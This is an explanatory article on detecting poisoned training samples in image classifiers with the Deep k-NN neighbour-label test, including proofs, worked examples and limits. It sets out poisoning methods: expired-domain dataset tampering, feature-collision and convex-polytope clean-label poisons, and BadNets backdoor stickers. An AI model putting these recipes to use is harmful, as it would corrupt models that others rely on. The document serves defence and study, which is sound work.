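# Detecting poisoned training samples with deep k-nearest-neighbour label tests

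## What are poisoned training samples, and what is a feature space?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "airplane". To build one, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network gives the right label for most pictures in a training set, a collection of examples that already have labels. In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds training examples so that the finished model does something the attacker wants. Each altered or added example is called a poison. One simple defence, Deep k-NN, removes every training example whose label differs from the most common label among the examples nearest to it, with distance measured in the network's internal representation.

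### How poisons get into a training set

The largest sets of captioned images contain billions of entries, too many to check one by one. Programs collect ("scrape") the images and captions from the web. The publisher of such a dataset often distributes only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this lets anyone change a dataset's images by buying expired web domains. The new owner of a domain can put any picture at the old address, and the next person to download the dataset gets that picture with the old caption. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, and an attack may need far fewer. In a simulation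 on their own copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) and made the resulting model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

They also bought a few of the expired domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. Cruder poisoning has happened. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with users and picked up offensive statements.

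A dataset's publisher can prevent attacks through expired domains by listing a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, because a swapped image will fail the check. But an image that was already poisoned when the publisher indexed it will pass, so the defender also needs a way to judge the examples themselves.

### Three kinds of attack

In label flipping, the crudest kind of poisoning, the attacker gives an example a wrong label without changing the example itself. According to Securelist, the research site of the security firm Kaspersky, spam groups tried this on Google's spam filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam".

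A clean-label poison is harder to spot because its label looks correct to a human. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe a face-recognition system trained on scraped photographs. The attacker posts a slightly altered photo of one person and waits for a scraper to collect it. Whoever labels the photo names that person correctly, but a system trained on it may later misidentify a second person, whom the attacker chose in advance, as the first.

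The target is the input that the attacker wants misclassified, here a photo of the second person, and it is not in the training set. The target's true class is the class it belongs to, and the poison class is the class whose label the poisons carry. The attack is triggerless, meaning that nobody has to alter the target, which matters if the camera stands at a staffed security desk, for example. An attacker who controlled the labels could insert a copy of the target under the wrong name, but anyone checking labels would notice.

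The alterations are small. Papers usually state a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues changed no pixel value by more than 2, and the attack still worked every time.

In a backdoor attack, the model errs whenever an input carries a pattern that the attacker planted during training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier for US street signs that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a particular sticker. Accuracy on signs without the sticker fell by less than one percentage point, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. The attacker does have to alter the input at test time, but can make the model misclassify any input that carries the sticker. Gu and colleagues paired the pattern with false labels. Other attackers plant it only in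 images that already belong to the poison class, which makes those poisons clean-label as well.

### What human inspectors miss

Most experiments on these attacks use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, and the other 10,000 are for testing.

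People often fail to spot poisoned images by eye. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, a paper on a later defence, cite a finding that professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that alter an image but leave its label intact. The figure comes from an experiment that Zeng, Pan and colleagues reported in *META-SIFT* (2022). They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Three inspectors checked each set, looking at every image with its label and deciding whether it was clean.

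The 86% average covers only the five attacks that change the image but not the label. The inspectors flagged about 9% of the clean images. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss about 90% of the poisons, so the inspectors did barely better than guessing. They did much better when the labels were false, catching 91.67% of the poisons in the label-flipping attack and missing an average of 10.8% across ten attacks that changed both image and label.

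The 86% figure comes from one dataset of very small pictures and may not hold for other images. Zeng and colleagues leave open how people would do at higher resolution. Still, the study is good evidence that people glancing at a picture mostly check whether the label fits it, and a clean-label poison is designed to pass that check.

### Layers, features and distance

A computer stores a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels. Comparing these numbers directly is a poor way to measure how alike two images are. Two photos of the same frog can differ in nearly every pixel if one is shifted a little to the left. Photos of a frog and a truck may match in most pixels if both have the same grey background.

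A neural network re-describes the image in stages, called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \sigma(W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the image, $a_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and σ might be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights $W_i$ and the offsets $b_i$. In image networks, the early layers typically respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones. The output layer computes one score per class from the output of the layer before it, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

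Cut off the output layer and what remains is the feature extractor, written φ. It turns an image x into a vector φ(x), and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. Its size depends on the network: Shafahi and colleagues worked with 2,048 numbers per image in a large network and 193 in a small one. The distance between two images in feature space is usually the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their vectors,

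$$d(x, x') = \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x') \rVert_2 ,$$

which means: subtract the vectors entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the root. A small distance means that the two images look alike to the output layer, whatever their pixels look like.

Images of one class tend to lie close together in this space. The output layer can only compare weighted sums, so the boundaries it draws between classes are flat, and the earlier layers have to arrange the classes so that flat boundaries can separate them. Training goes well beyond this separation, an effect that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They measured three families of networks on seven image datasets and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set. The feature vectors of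 each class shrank towards their average, the class averages moved to equal distances from one another, and the networks ended up assigning each image to the class with the nearest average.

The gathering happens gradually across layers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, found that the first layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10 already make the classes separable by flat boundaries, and the later layers compress each class and push different classes apart. For a simplified network without the function σ, they proved under certain assumptions about the data and weights that the spread within classes shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each layer. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived a similar law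 from different assumptions, also for linear networks. The evidence for ordinary, non-linear networks is experimental but points the same way, and *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have also found a weaker form of collapse in intermediate layers. These results favour measuring distances between examples in a late layer.

### Transfer learning and from-scratch training

However, collapse groups training examples by their assigned labels, even when those labels are wrong. A network that trains on a poisoned example for long enough may therefore place it among the other examples with the same label, so it matters how the network was trained.

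In from-scratch training, all weights start at random values and the training set determines every layer. In transfer learning, the user adapts a network already trained on other data to a new task, which saves a great deal of computation and works with few examples. In its simplest form, the user freezes φ and trains only a new output layer, so the new training set, including any poisoned samples, does not affect the feature space.

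Shafahi and colleagues first froze a pretrained network and trained a new output layer to tell dogs from fish. The attacker altered a picture of one class until its feature vector lay very close to the target's, while the picture still looked like its own class. Adding one such poison to the training data made the model misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. Training tilted the output layer's boundary by 23 degrees on average, which placed the poison on the side that matched its label, and the target on the same side. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a perfect success rate is unusual. Their output layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it was bound to fit every image, including the poison.

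They then let all layers adjust, on CIFAR-10. This time the boundary hardly moved. The earlier layers changed instead, and the poison's feature vector returned to the other images of its labelled class, leaving the target behind. To succeed in up to 60% of trials, the attacker now needed about 50 poisons and a further trick, a faint overlay of the target on each poison. (This second experiment also began from pretrained weights, so it is a halfway case and not from-scratch training.)

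Poisons are easier to detect by their neighbours when the network is frozen, because they stay where the attacker put them in feature space, next to the target and probably among images of the target's true class.

### The nearest-neighbour vote

The k-nearest-neighbour vote is one of the oldest classification methods. It labels a new point by finding the k nearest labelled examples and taking their most common label, called the plurality label. Suppose k = 5 and the five nearest images are labelled frog, frog, cat, deer and ship. The vote gives "frog", although only two of the five images have that label. The method has no training step of its own, and its results depend heavily on k and on how distance is measured. If k is small, a few unusual neighbours can decide the vote, and if k is very large, the vote includes examples that have little to do with the new point.

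### Measuring a defence

Suppose a CIFAR-10 training set contains 500 poisons among its 50,000 images, and a defence removes 800 images, of which 400 are poisons. Its recall, the share of poisons removed, is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Its precision, the share of removed images that are poisons, is 400 out of 800, or 50%. The other 400 removed images are clean, about 0.8% of the clean data. Recall and precision should be read together, because deleting the entire training set would give a recall of 100% but a precision of 1%.

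The attack success rate measures how often an attack still works, which is what the defender ultimately cares about. For a triggerless attack, researchers repeat the whole experiment with fresh targets and poisons, and the rate is the share of trials in which the model puts the target into the poison class. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials for each triggerless attack on CIFAR-10, so a single trial moves the rate by five percentage points, and a gap between 10% and 15% is no evidence that one defence beats another. For a backdoor attack, the rate is the share of test images with the planted pattern that the model puts into the poison class, excluding images that belong there anyway.

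Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. It shows how much a defence harms the model's ordinary performance, since a model trained on too little data is less accurate. It is nearly useless for detecting a triggerless attack, because one misclassified target among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

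## How does the nearest-neighbour label test work?

Deep k-NN is a filter that runs once, before the user trains or fine-tunes the final model. Peri, Gupta and colleagues proposed it in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) as a defence against triggerless clean-label attacks. The defender needs the labelled training set, a feature extractor φ and a value for k, but does not need to know the target, the poison class or whether anyone attacked the data.

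### The algorithm

The defence treats every training example in the same way:

1. Run the image $x_i$ through the network and store its feature vector $\varphi(x_i)$.
2. Find the k training examples whose feature vectors lie closest to it in Euclidean distance.
3. Count the labels of these k neighbours.
4. Keep the example if its own label $y_i$ is the most common label, or ties for most common. Otherwise remove it.

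If $v_i(c)$ is the number of the k neighbours with label c, the defence keeps example i exactly when

$$v_i(y_i) = \max_c v_i(c).$$

Suppose k = 5 and an example's nearest neighbours are labelled frog, frog, ship, ship and cat. Frog and ship tie for the most common label, so the test keeps the example if it is labelled frog or ship and removes it if it is labelled cat.

Every vote uses the full training set, including examples that have already failed the test, so the order in which the program checks examples doesn't affect the result. The defence drops the examples that fail rather than correcting their labels, and the user trains on the rest.

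A clean-label poison has the label that a careful person would give it. The label test can still catch it because the attack moves the poison's feature vector away from those of the other examples with that label.

### Where feature collision puts a poison

Take a target that is a frog, and an attacker who wants the model to call it a ship. In the feature collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues, the attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a ship, the base image b, and looks for the image

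$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where t is the target. The first term is small when the poison lies close to the target in feature space. The second is small when the poison's pixels are close to those of the base image, so that people still see a ship. The number β sets the balance between the two. A larger β gives a more faithful ship that lies further from the target. Both terms can be small at once because φ is highly non-linear, and many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large move in feature space.

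The resulting distances can be very short. In their experiment on dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues stopped adjusting a poison once it came within 3 units of the target. They based this threshold on the smallest distance between any two training images, so a poison that met it was closer to its target than any two clean training images were to each other.

A poison that close to the target has nearly the same neighbours as the target. By the triangle inequality, if the poison lies within δ of the target, its distance to any third image y differs from the target's distance to y by at most δ:

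$$\lvert d(p, y) - d(t, y) \rvert \le d(p, t) \le \delta .$$

Suppose the target's m nearest clean images are all frogs, the furthest of them at distance r, and the nearest clean image of any other class is at distance R. If the poison is within δ of the target, the m frogs lie within r + δ of the poison, and every clean image that is not a frog is at least R − δ from it. If R − r is more than 2δ, the poison's m nearest clean neighbours must all be frogs. The poison is labelled "ship", so its label differs from theirs.

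The attacker cannot easily move the poison away from the target, because the poison moves the class boundary over the target only by lying next to it. Using several poisons changes the vote, though. If each lies within δ of the target, they all lie within 2δ of one another, so they will often be each other's nearest neighbours.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision requires every entry of the poison's feature vector to match the target's, which can put thousands of constraints on one picture. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that traces of the target then appear in the poisons, such as a fish's tail in a picture of a hook. The match also tends to fail when the victim uses a different network from the attacker's.

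Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, spreads several poisons around the target. The aim is to make the target's feature vector a weighted average of the poisons' vectors:

$$\varphi(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\, \varphi(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j = 1 .$$

The target then lies in the convex hull of the poisons, which is the line segment between them if there are two and a triangle if there are three. Zhu and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target "ship".

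One direction of the proof is short. Let g be the score for "ship" minus the score for some other class. A linear classifier computes g as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, so the value at the target is the same weighted average of the values at the poisons:

$$g(\varphi(t)) = \sum_j c_j\, g(\varphi(p_j)) .$$

If all the values on the right are positive, the value on the left is too. Conversely, if the target lies outside the hull, a flat boundary separates it from the hull, so some linear classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and the target something else.

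In practice the attacker does not know the victim's network, so they use several substitutes. They try to bring the target into the hull, or at least close to it, in every substitute while keeping each poison within its perturbation budget.

These poisons may lie much further from the target than in a feature collision, so the triangle inequality no longer guarantees that each one is among the frogs. The formula for g still gives a weaker guarantee when g is the ship score minus the frog score in the classifier before the attack. That classifier correctly labels the target "frog", so g is negative at the target, and the weighted average of g over the poisons must equal that negative value. At least one poison must therefore be on the frogs' side of the boundary, and the poisons' weighted average is as deep on that side as the target.

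In a one-dimensional example, the frogs gather around 0, the ships gather around 10, and the target is at 1. Poisons at −1 and 3 surround the target, and both lie near the frogs. Poisons at −8 and 10 also surround the target and have the same average of 1. The poison at 10 lies among the ships and passes the test. The poison at −8 lies beyond the frogs, but its nearest neighbours are still frogs, so it fails. Once it is removed, the poison at 10 cannot surround the target alone and is no more useful to the attacker than an ordinary ship. The defence can therefore stop this kind of attack without finding every poison.

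Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) found in *Bullseye Polytope* that convex polytope attacks produce uneven weights. Some poisons contribute relatively little, so they can lie elsewhere without moving the average much. Their own attack makes all the weights equal, which puts the target at the centre of the poisons. With either attack, a typical poison should lie on the frogs' side. In a plot by Peri and colleagues of one network's feature space, the poisons of one convex polytope attack almost surround the target, which is consistent with this.

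### How large must k be?

Suppose that n poisons with the label "ship" lie together among frogs. The worst case for the defender is that the nearest neighbours of each poison are the other n − 1 poisons. The remaining k − (n − 1) neighbours are frogs, and they win the vote if

$$k - (n-1) > n-1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k > 2(n-1).$$

If fewer of the other poisons are among the k nearest neighbours, the frog majority is larger. The condition is therefore enough whenever the neighbourhood contains only frogs and poisons.

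Peri and colleagues give a slightly stricter rule, k > 2n. The difference depends on whether an example counts as its own neighbour. Their definition of the neighbourhood does not expressly exclude the example, and its distance to itself is zero. If it counts, the label "ship" gets n votes and k > 2n is exactly right. But they also say that k = 3 will almost always deal with two poisons, which works only if the example does not count, so that "ship" gets one vote and "frog" gets two. Anyone who implements the test should check this detail, because at k = 1 a version that counts the example itself would never remove anything.

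This example uses the setting from Zhu and colleagues, which Peri and colleagues also used, with 500 training images (50 per class), five poisons labelled "ship" and a frog as the target. The five poisons are assumed to form a tight group, which is the worst case. The table also shows the vote for a clean frog whose nearest neighbours are the five poisons.

| k | Votes around a poison | Result for the poison | Votes around the nearby frog | Result for the frog |
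|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 ship, 0 frog | stays | 3 ship, 0 frog | goes |
| 8 | 4 ship, 4 frog | stays (tie) | 5 ship, 3 frog | goes |
| 9 | 4 ship, 5 frog | goes | 5 ship, 4 frog | goes |
| 10 | 4 ship, 6 frog | goes | 5 ship, 5 frog | stays (tie) |

At k = 3, all of a poison's neighbours are other poisons with the same label, so the test keeps it. At k = 8, the vote is tied and the poison stays because its label, "ship", is among the most common. The smallest k that removes the poison is 9, and k = 10 removes it by a margin of two votes.

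The last two columns show that if k is too small, the defence may keep the poisons and remove the clean frogs next to them, which would have helped the model classify the target correctly. A clean frog beside the group of poisons has up to n of them among its neighbours, so it is safe from removal once k is at least 2n. This is a decent reason to prefer the stricter rule.

Ties also make even values of k more lenient than odd ones. If a neighbourhood contains only two labels, an even k never removes an example that k − 1 would have kept, because the extra neighbour can at most turn a one-vote majority for the example's label into a tie, which still keeps the example. Measurements by Aghakhani and colleagues are consistent with this. Of five Bullseye Polytope poisons, the defence removed an average of 3.18 at k = 1 but 2.42 at k = 2, and 3.81 at k = 3 but 3.48 at k = 4.

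With three or more labels in the neighbourhood, a poison can survive with less than half of the vote. Four ships, three frogs and three birds are enough to keep it at k = 10. If the votes against the poison may be split among c classes, the largest of these classes gets at least a 1/c share of them, so the defender can be sure of a win when

$$k > (c+1)(n-1).$$

For five poisons and two opposing classes, k must be at least 13. Peri and colleagues report that neighbourhoods usually contain only the poison class and the target's true class. In that case, c = 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

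The defender does not know n, so has to guess high. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. In the example, this means 50 to 100, far more than five poisons require.

### When no k works

Raising k helps only while it brings in more frogs. Let m be the number of frogs in the region around the poisons. Those frogs can never cast more than m votes, while the other poisons can cast n − 1. If

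$$n - 1 \ge m ,$$

the frogs can at best tie, and the poison stays. Five poisons with four frogs around them produce a tie at k = 8, and at k = 9 the next neighbour comes from somewhere else, perhaps a bird, which does not break the tie in the frogs' favour. A fifth frog would have settled it. A much larger k might still remove the poison by drawing in some bigger class from further away, but then the vote has little to do with the poison's surroundings, and clean frogs would fail for the same reason.

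When m is larger than n − 1, every k in the range

$$2(n-1) < k \le m + n - 1$$

works in the worst case described above. For five poisons and 50 frogs, that is any k from 9 to 54. Beyond 54 the neighbourhood has run out of frogs and takes in other classes. In this example the poisons still fail, because the training set contains 50 ships including the poisons, so a poison can have at most 49 other ships among its neighbours against 50 frogs.

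The same majority vote can also remove clean images when k is too large. For a clean frog image, the training set contains 49 other frogs and 50 ships. If ships are the nearest class to frogs, a neighbourhood of k = 99 contains all of them, and the frog label loses by 50 votes to 49. This is why the recommended range stops at about twice the class size. At k = 499, the largest possible value, every image has 49 neighbours with its own label and 50 with each of the other nine, so the defence deletes the whole training set.

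The ceiling matters most when the target's true class is rare. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker can overwhelm the vote by adding more poisons than this class has training images, and that a target belonging to none of the training classes may have no suitable group of images around it. Peri and colleagues suggest repeating the images of each smaller class until it is as large as the largest one. Each copy lies at the same point in feature space and has its own vote. For example, ten poisons beside a class of five frog images are above the ceiling. If the defender repeats each frog image ten times, there are 50 frog votes, and k = 19 is enough for the frog images to outvote the poisons.

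If the poison class is rare, copying its samples multiplies the poisons too. Five poisons repeated five times become 25, and the k the defender needs rises from 9 to 49. The experiments did not cover this case, since they shrank only the target's true class.

### What the test takes for granted

The test needs a trustworthy feature extractor, because it counts neighbours in feature space. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all of the network's layers, the poison moved back towards its labelled class in that space. The poison's neighbours then share its label, and the test passes it. Peri and colleagues avoided this problem by using networks they had trained on clean images. A defender who has only the suspect dataset must either use a network trained on other data or measure distances in a feature space that the poisons have influenced.

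Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much the choice of feature space matters. They used a backdoor attack that changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, mostly by labelling dogs as cats, and leaves the images unchanged. They scored each training example by the share of its nearest neighbours with a different label, and computed this score in different feature spaces. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

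In the features of a network trained on the poisoned labels, the score reached only 0.546. In those of DINOv2, a public image network that had never used any of these labels, it reached 0.967. As a control, Dey and Islam also trained the first network on the correct labels, and there the score reached 0.995. The control rules out the explanation that this kind of network simply produces poor features for the task. The poisoned labels had spoiled them. (They compared feature vectors by the angle between them, but they first scaled every vector to length 1, which makes the ranking of neighbours the same as with Euclidean distance.)

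These were false labels on unaltered images, so the numbers do not carry over directly to clean-label poisons. But the mechanism is the same one that Shafahi and colleagues observed, and the gap is very large. There seems to be little reason to run the test on features trained on the suspect labels if a usable outside network is available.

The classes also have to be compact and well separated, so that most clean examples have neighbours of their own class. Some pairs of classes overlap even in good features. Dey and Islam found that for 265 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 dogs, at least half of the nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features were cats. The test would accept any of these images if it were labelled "cat", and would remove many of them if they were correctly labelled "dog". No trucks had deer as at least half of their nearest neighbours. The test's reliability therefore depends on which two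 classes the attacker picks.

Finally, the poisons have to lie close to the target's true class. The condition on k applies only to poisons already surrounded by samples from that class, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may be less effective against attacks that do not produce this clustering. Meeting the condition is not enough on its own. Han and colleagues met it easily by setting k to the class size of 5,000 against 500 poisons, but they found only a minority of the poisons. This suggests that many lay outside the target's true class.

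### The cost of finding neighbours

Extracting the features takes one pass through the network per image. The search's computation grows faster with the number of examples, because a straightforward program compares every pair. For N examples with d features each, it calculates N(N − 1)/2 distances, each taking about d multiplications. CIFAR-10's training set has about 1.25 billion pairs, so with 2,048 features the search takes about 2.6 trillion multiplications.

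A modern graphics card can handle this easily. Dey and Islam report that a neighbour count over the same 50,000 images, with 384 features each, takes seconds once the features are stored. A table of all the distances would fill about 5 gigabytes, but a program can save memory by working through the images in blocks and keeping only the k nearest neighbours of each. The small training sets typical of transfer learning pose no difficulty, as 500 images have fewer than 125,000 pairs.

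A web-scale dataset such as LAION-400M has 8,000 times as many images as CIFAR-10's training set, and therefore about 64 million times as many pairs to compare. A defender would need an approximate search, which divides the feature space into regions and looks only in the few nearest to the image being tested. This search misses some neighbours, but losing a few votes out of thousands would rarely change the plurality label.

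## Where does the test come from, and what can be proved about it?

The label test is much older than clean-label poisoning. It began as a way to clean up data that no one had tampered with, and most of the theory behind it assumes that errors occur by chance.

### Wilson's editing rule

Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, looked for a good way to classify inputs such as handwritten characters from a few labelled samples. Wilson's rule first deletes every sample whose label differs from the majority label of its K nearest neighbours among the other samples, with ties broken at random. It then gives each new input the label of the nearest remaining sample.

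In this setting, the two classes overlap, so the same measurements can come from either, and every sample is correctly labelled. Suppose 90% of the samples in some region belong to class A and 10% to class B. Copying the nearest sample's label gives the wrong answer 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while always answering "A" would be wrong only 10% of the time, which is the best any rule can do. With K = 3, the editing keeps an A sample with probability 0.972 and a B sample with probability 0.028. About 99.7% of the samples kept are then A samples, and copying the nearest one's label is wrong 10.3% of the time.

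Wilson proved that such calculations are correct in the limit of very many samples. The proof is long because nearby samples share neighbours, so their deletions are not independent. In one example, with two bell curves whose centres lie four standard deviations apart, editing with K = 3 came within about 10% of the lowest possible error rate. The proof assumes that the samples themselves are drawn independently from fixed distributions, and an attacker's samples don't meet that assumption.

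Peri and colleagues kept Wilson's first step almost unchanged, but they measure distance in a network's feature space, allow any number of classes, and keep an example whose label ties for most common. They also need a larger k so that clean examples can outvote groups of poisoned ones. In the second step, they replace the nearest-neighbour classifier with a neural network trained on the remaining examples.

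### Correcting flipped labels

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used the neighbour vote to defend against an attacker who flips labels. Their method relabels suspicious examples rather than deleting them. If the most common label among an example's k nearest neighbours has at least a chosen share of the votes, the example receives that label. They set the share to one half and tested only two-class problems, where the leading label always has at least half of the votes, so in effect every example took its neighbours' majority label.

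In experiments by Paudice and colleagues, the attacker flipped whichever labels did most harm to a linear classifier. They expected many of these examples to lie far from the class boundary, where a wrong label stands out. With 20 of 100 training labels flipped, the average test error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on images of the digits 1 and 7. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on the breast-cancer and spam data and close to it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. The defender also needed 100 trusted examples to choose k.

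This method compares raw inputs, such as pixel values, which would be a serious weakness against clean-label poisons because they barely change the pixels. A slightly altered ship has nearly the same neighbours as the original picture, so the vote gives no new evidence of the change. Relabelling would also be a problem, even in a good feature space, because it would put the label "frog" on a picture that plainly shows a ship. Removing the picture loses one training example but adds no false label.

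### Checking predictions at test time

Deep k-NN is easy to confuse with the similarly named method that Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* for a different problem. They wanted to recognise test inputs on which a trained network's prediction is unreliable, including inputs altered to fool the network.

The method finds the test input's k nearest training examples separately at every layer of the network. For each candidate label, it counts how many of these neighbours have a different label. It then compares this count with the counts for a calibration set of a few hundred labelled examples not used in training. The label's score is the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high.

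For example, a network with four layers and k = 75 gives 300 neighbours. If 30 of them are not labelled "frog", and 600 of 750 calibration examples have at least 30 neighbours whose labels differ from their own, "frog" scores 0.8. The method predicts the label with the highest score and reports that score as the prediction's credibility. If the highest score is only 0.02, the training data offer little support for any label.

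Papernot and McDaniel test new inputs and trust the training set, so a poisoned training example would vote on new inputs but never be tested itself. Peri and colleagues test the training examples before the final training, using one layer and no calibration set.

### Filtering noisy labels

The most closely related method, published in the same year as the poisoning defence, is meant to remove ordinary labelling mistakes. In *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020) train a preliminary network and use its class scores as the feature vector (ten numbers per image for CIFAR-10). They keep an example only if the neighbour vote matches its label, then train a second network on the remaining examples. If the user has a small trusted set, its examples take part in the vote and are never removed. The trusted set also helps to decide whether to train the preliminary network on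 the noisy data at all.

On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data trusted and random wrong labels in the rest, the filter reduced the area under the curve of test error against noise rate from 6.74 to 5.03. It compared less well with rival methods on CIFAR-10 when all the mislabelled samples in a class had the same wrong label. Bahri and colleagues attribute this to structured errors being harder to outvote.

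They also concluded that a network trained on corrupted labels still produces useful features. That seems to contradict Dey and Islam, who found such features nearly useless for spotting mislabelled dogs. The type of error probably explains much of the difference. A network can learn a rule from a large group of dogs labelled "cat", but not from random mistakes.

Peri and colleagues use almost the same filter as Bahri and colleagues, but they take features from the layer before the class scores, in a network trained on clean images. Bahri and colleagues aim for high average accuracy, so a few wrong labels that survive the filter do little harm, whereas a defender against a triggerless attack has to protect one target, and a few surviving poisons may be enough to get it misclassified.

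### Why scattered errors lose the vote

Suppose a dataset has ten classes, and 20% of its labels are flipped at random, each to one of the nine wrong labels with equal probability. In a neighbourhood of k = 50 images that are all really frogs, an average of 40 still have the label "frog". The other ten are divided among nine wrong labels, so each wrong label gets about 1.1 votes.

For "ship" to win, chance would have to close a gap of about 39 votes. A standard bound on such events (the Chernoff bound) gives the probability that "ship" gets at least as many votes as "frog":

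$$P \le \left(1 - \left(\sqrt{0.8} - \sqrt{0.2/9}\right)^2\right)^{50} = \left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^{50} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-18}.$$

Even if every flipped frog were labelled "ship", the average neighbourhood would have 40 "frog" labels and 10 "ship" labels, and "ship" would get at least half of the votes in only about two neighbourhoods per million.

Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, proved a general version of this for two classes. If labels in both classes are flipped at random at the same rate, below one half, the error of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the lowest possible error as the dataset grows, just as it would without noise. For this to hold, k must also grow, but more slowly than the dataset. A single neighbour is not enough, because if the classes do not overlap and 20% of labels are wrong, a classifier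 that copies the nearest label will be wrong 20% of the time, however much data there is.

Unequal mislabelling rates can make the vote wrong where the classes overlap. Suppose 30% of cats are labelled "dog" and no dogs are labelled "cat". A region with 60% cats and 40% dogs then has 58% "dog" labels, so a larger k makes the vote more likely to give the wrong answer.

All of these calculations treat the labels in a neighbourhood as independent draws. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) showed that accuracy falls further when wrong labels are clustered. They changed 20% of the labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network trained on the data still reached nearly 100% accuracy when they scattered the changes at random, but only about 80% when they gave whole groups of similar images the same wrong label. They compare the clustered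 errors to those of an annotator who marks every poodle as a cat. Inside such a group, nearly all the neighbours have the same wrong label, so the vote fails there and works elsewhere.

An attacker can create this concentration on purpose, and needs far fewer examples because they only have to affect the neighbourhood of one target. Suppose 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisons. If these 500 poisons were scattered at random, a neighbourhood of 50 would contain half a poison on average. If the attacker could pack them all around one target, there would be ten times as many as needed to fill its neighbourhood. A clean-label poison labelled "ship" whose features lie among those of frogs counts the same in the vote as a frog whose label has been flipped to "ship".

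### The guarantee for arbitrary errors

Bahri and colleagues proved a theorem that does not require random errors. It allows any pattern of wrong labels, but the answer depends on how far apart the corrupted examples are. The theorem covers two classes, 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the probability that an uncorrupted example at position x has label 1. There are three assumptions:

1. The region where examples can occur has no infinitely thin parts. Any small ball centred in the region has at least a fixed fraction of its volume inside it.
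2. Examples are not vanishingly rare anywhere in the region, so a large enough sample covers all of it.
3. The probability p(x) changes smoothly. Between two points at distance r it changes by at most a constant times $r^\alpha$, for some α between 0 and 1.

The dataset consists of n clean examples, drawn independently, plus a set of corrupted ones. Let S be the smallest distance between any two corrupted examples, D the number of dimensions, and Δ a margin that excludes places where the two labels are almost equally likely. The theorem requires k to lie in the range

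$$K_l\,\frac{\log^2(1/\delta)\,\log n}{\Delta^2} \;\le\; k \;\le\; K_u \min\{S^D,\ \Delta^{D/\alpha}\}\, n ,$$

where $K_l$ and $K_u$ are constants that depend on the distribution of the clean data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the neighbour vote is right everywhere outside the excluded places. It agrees with an example's label exactly when that label is the more probable one at that position. A filter that follows the vote would therefore remove every example there with the less probable label and keep all the others.

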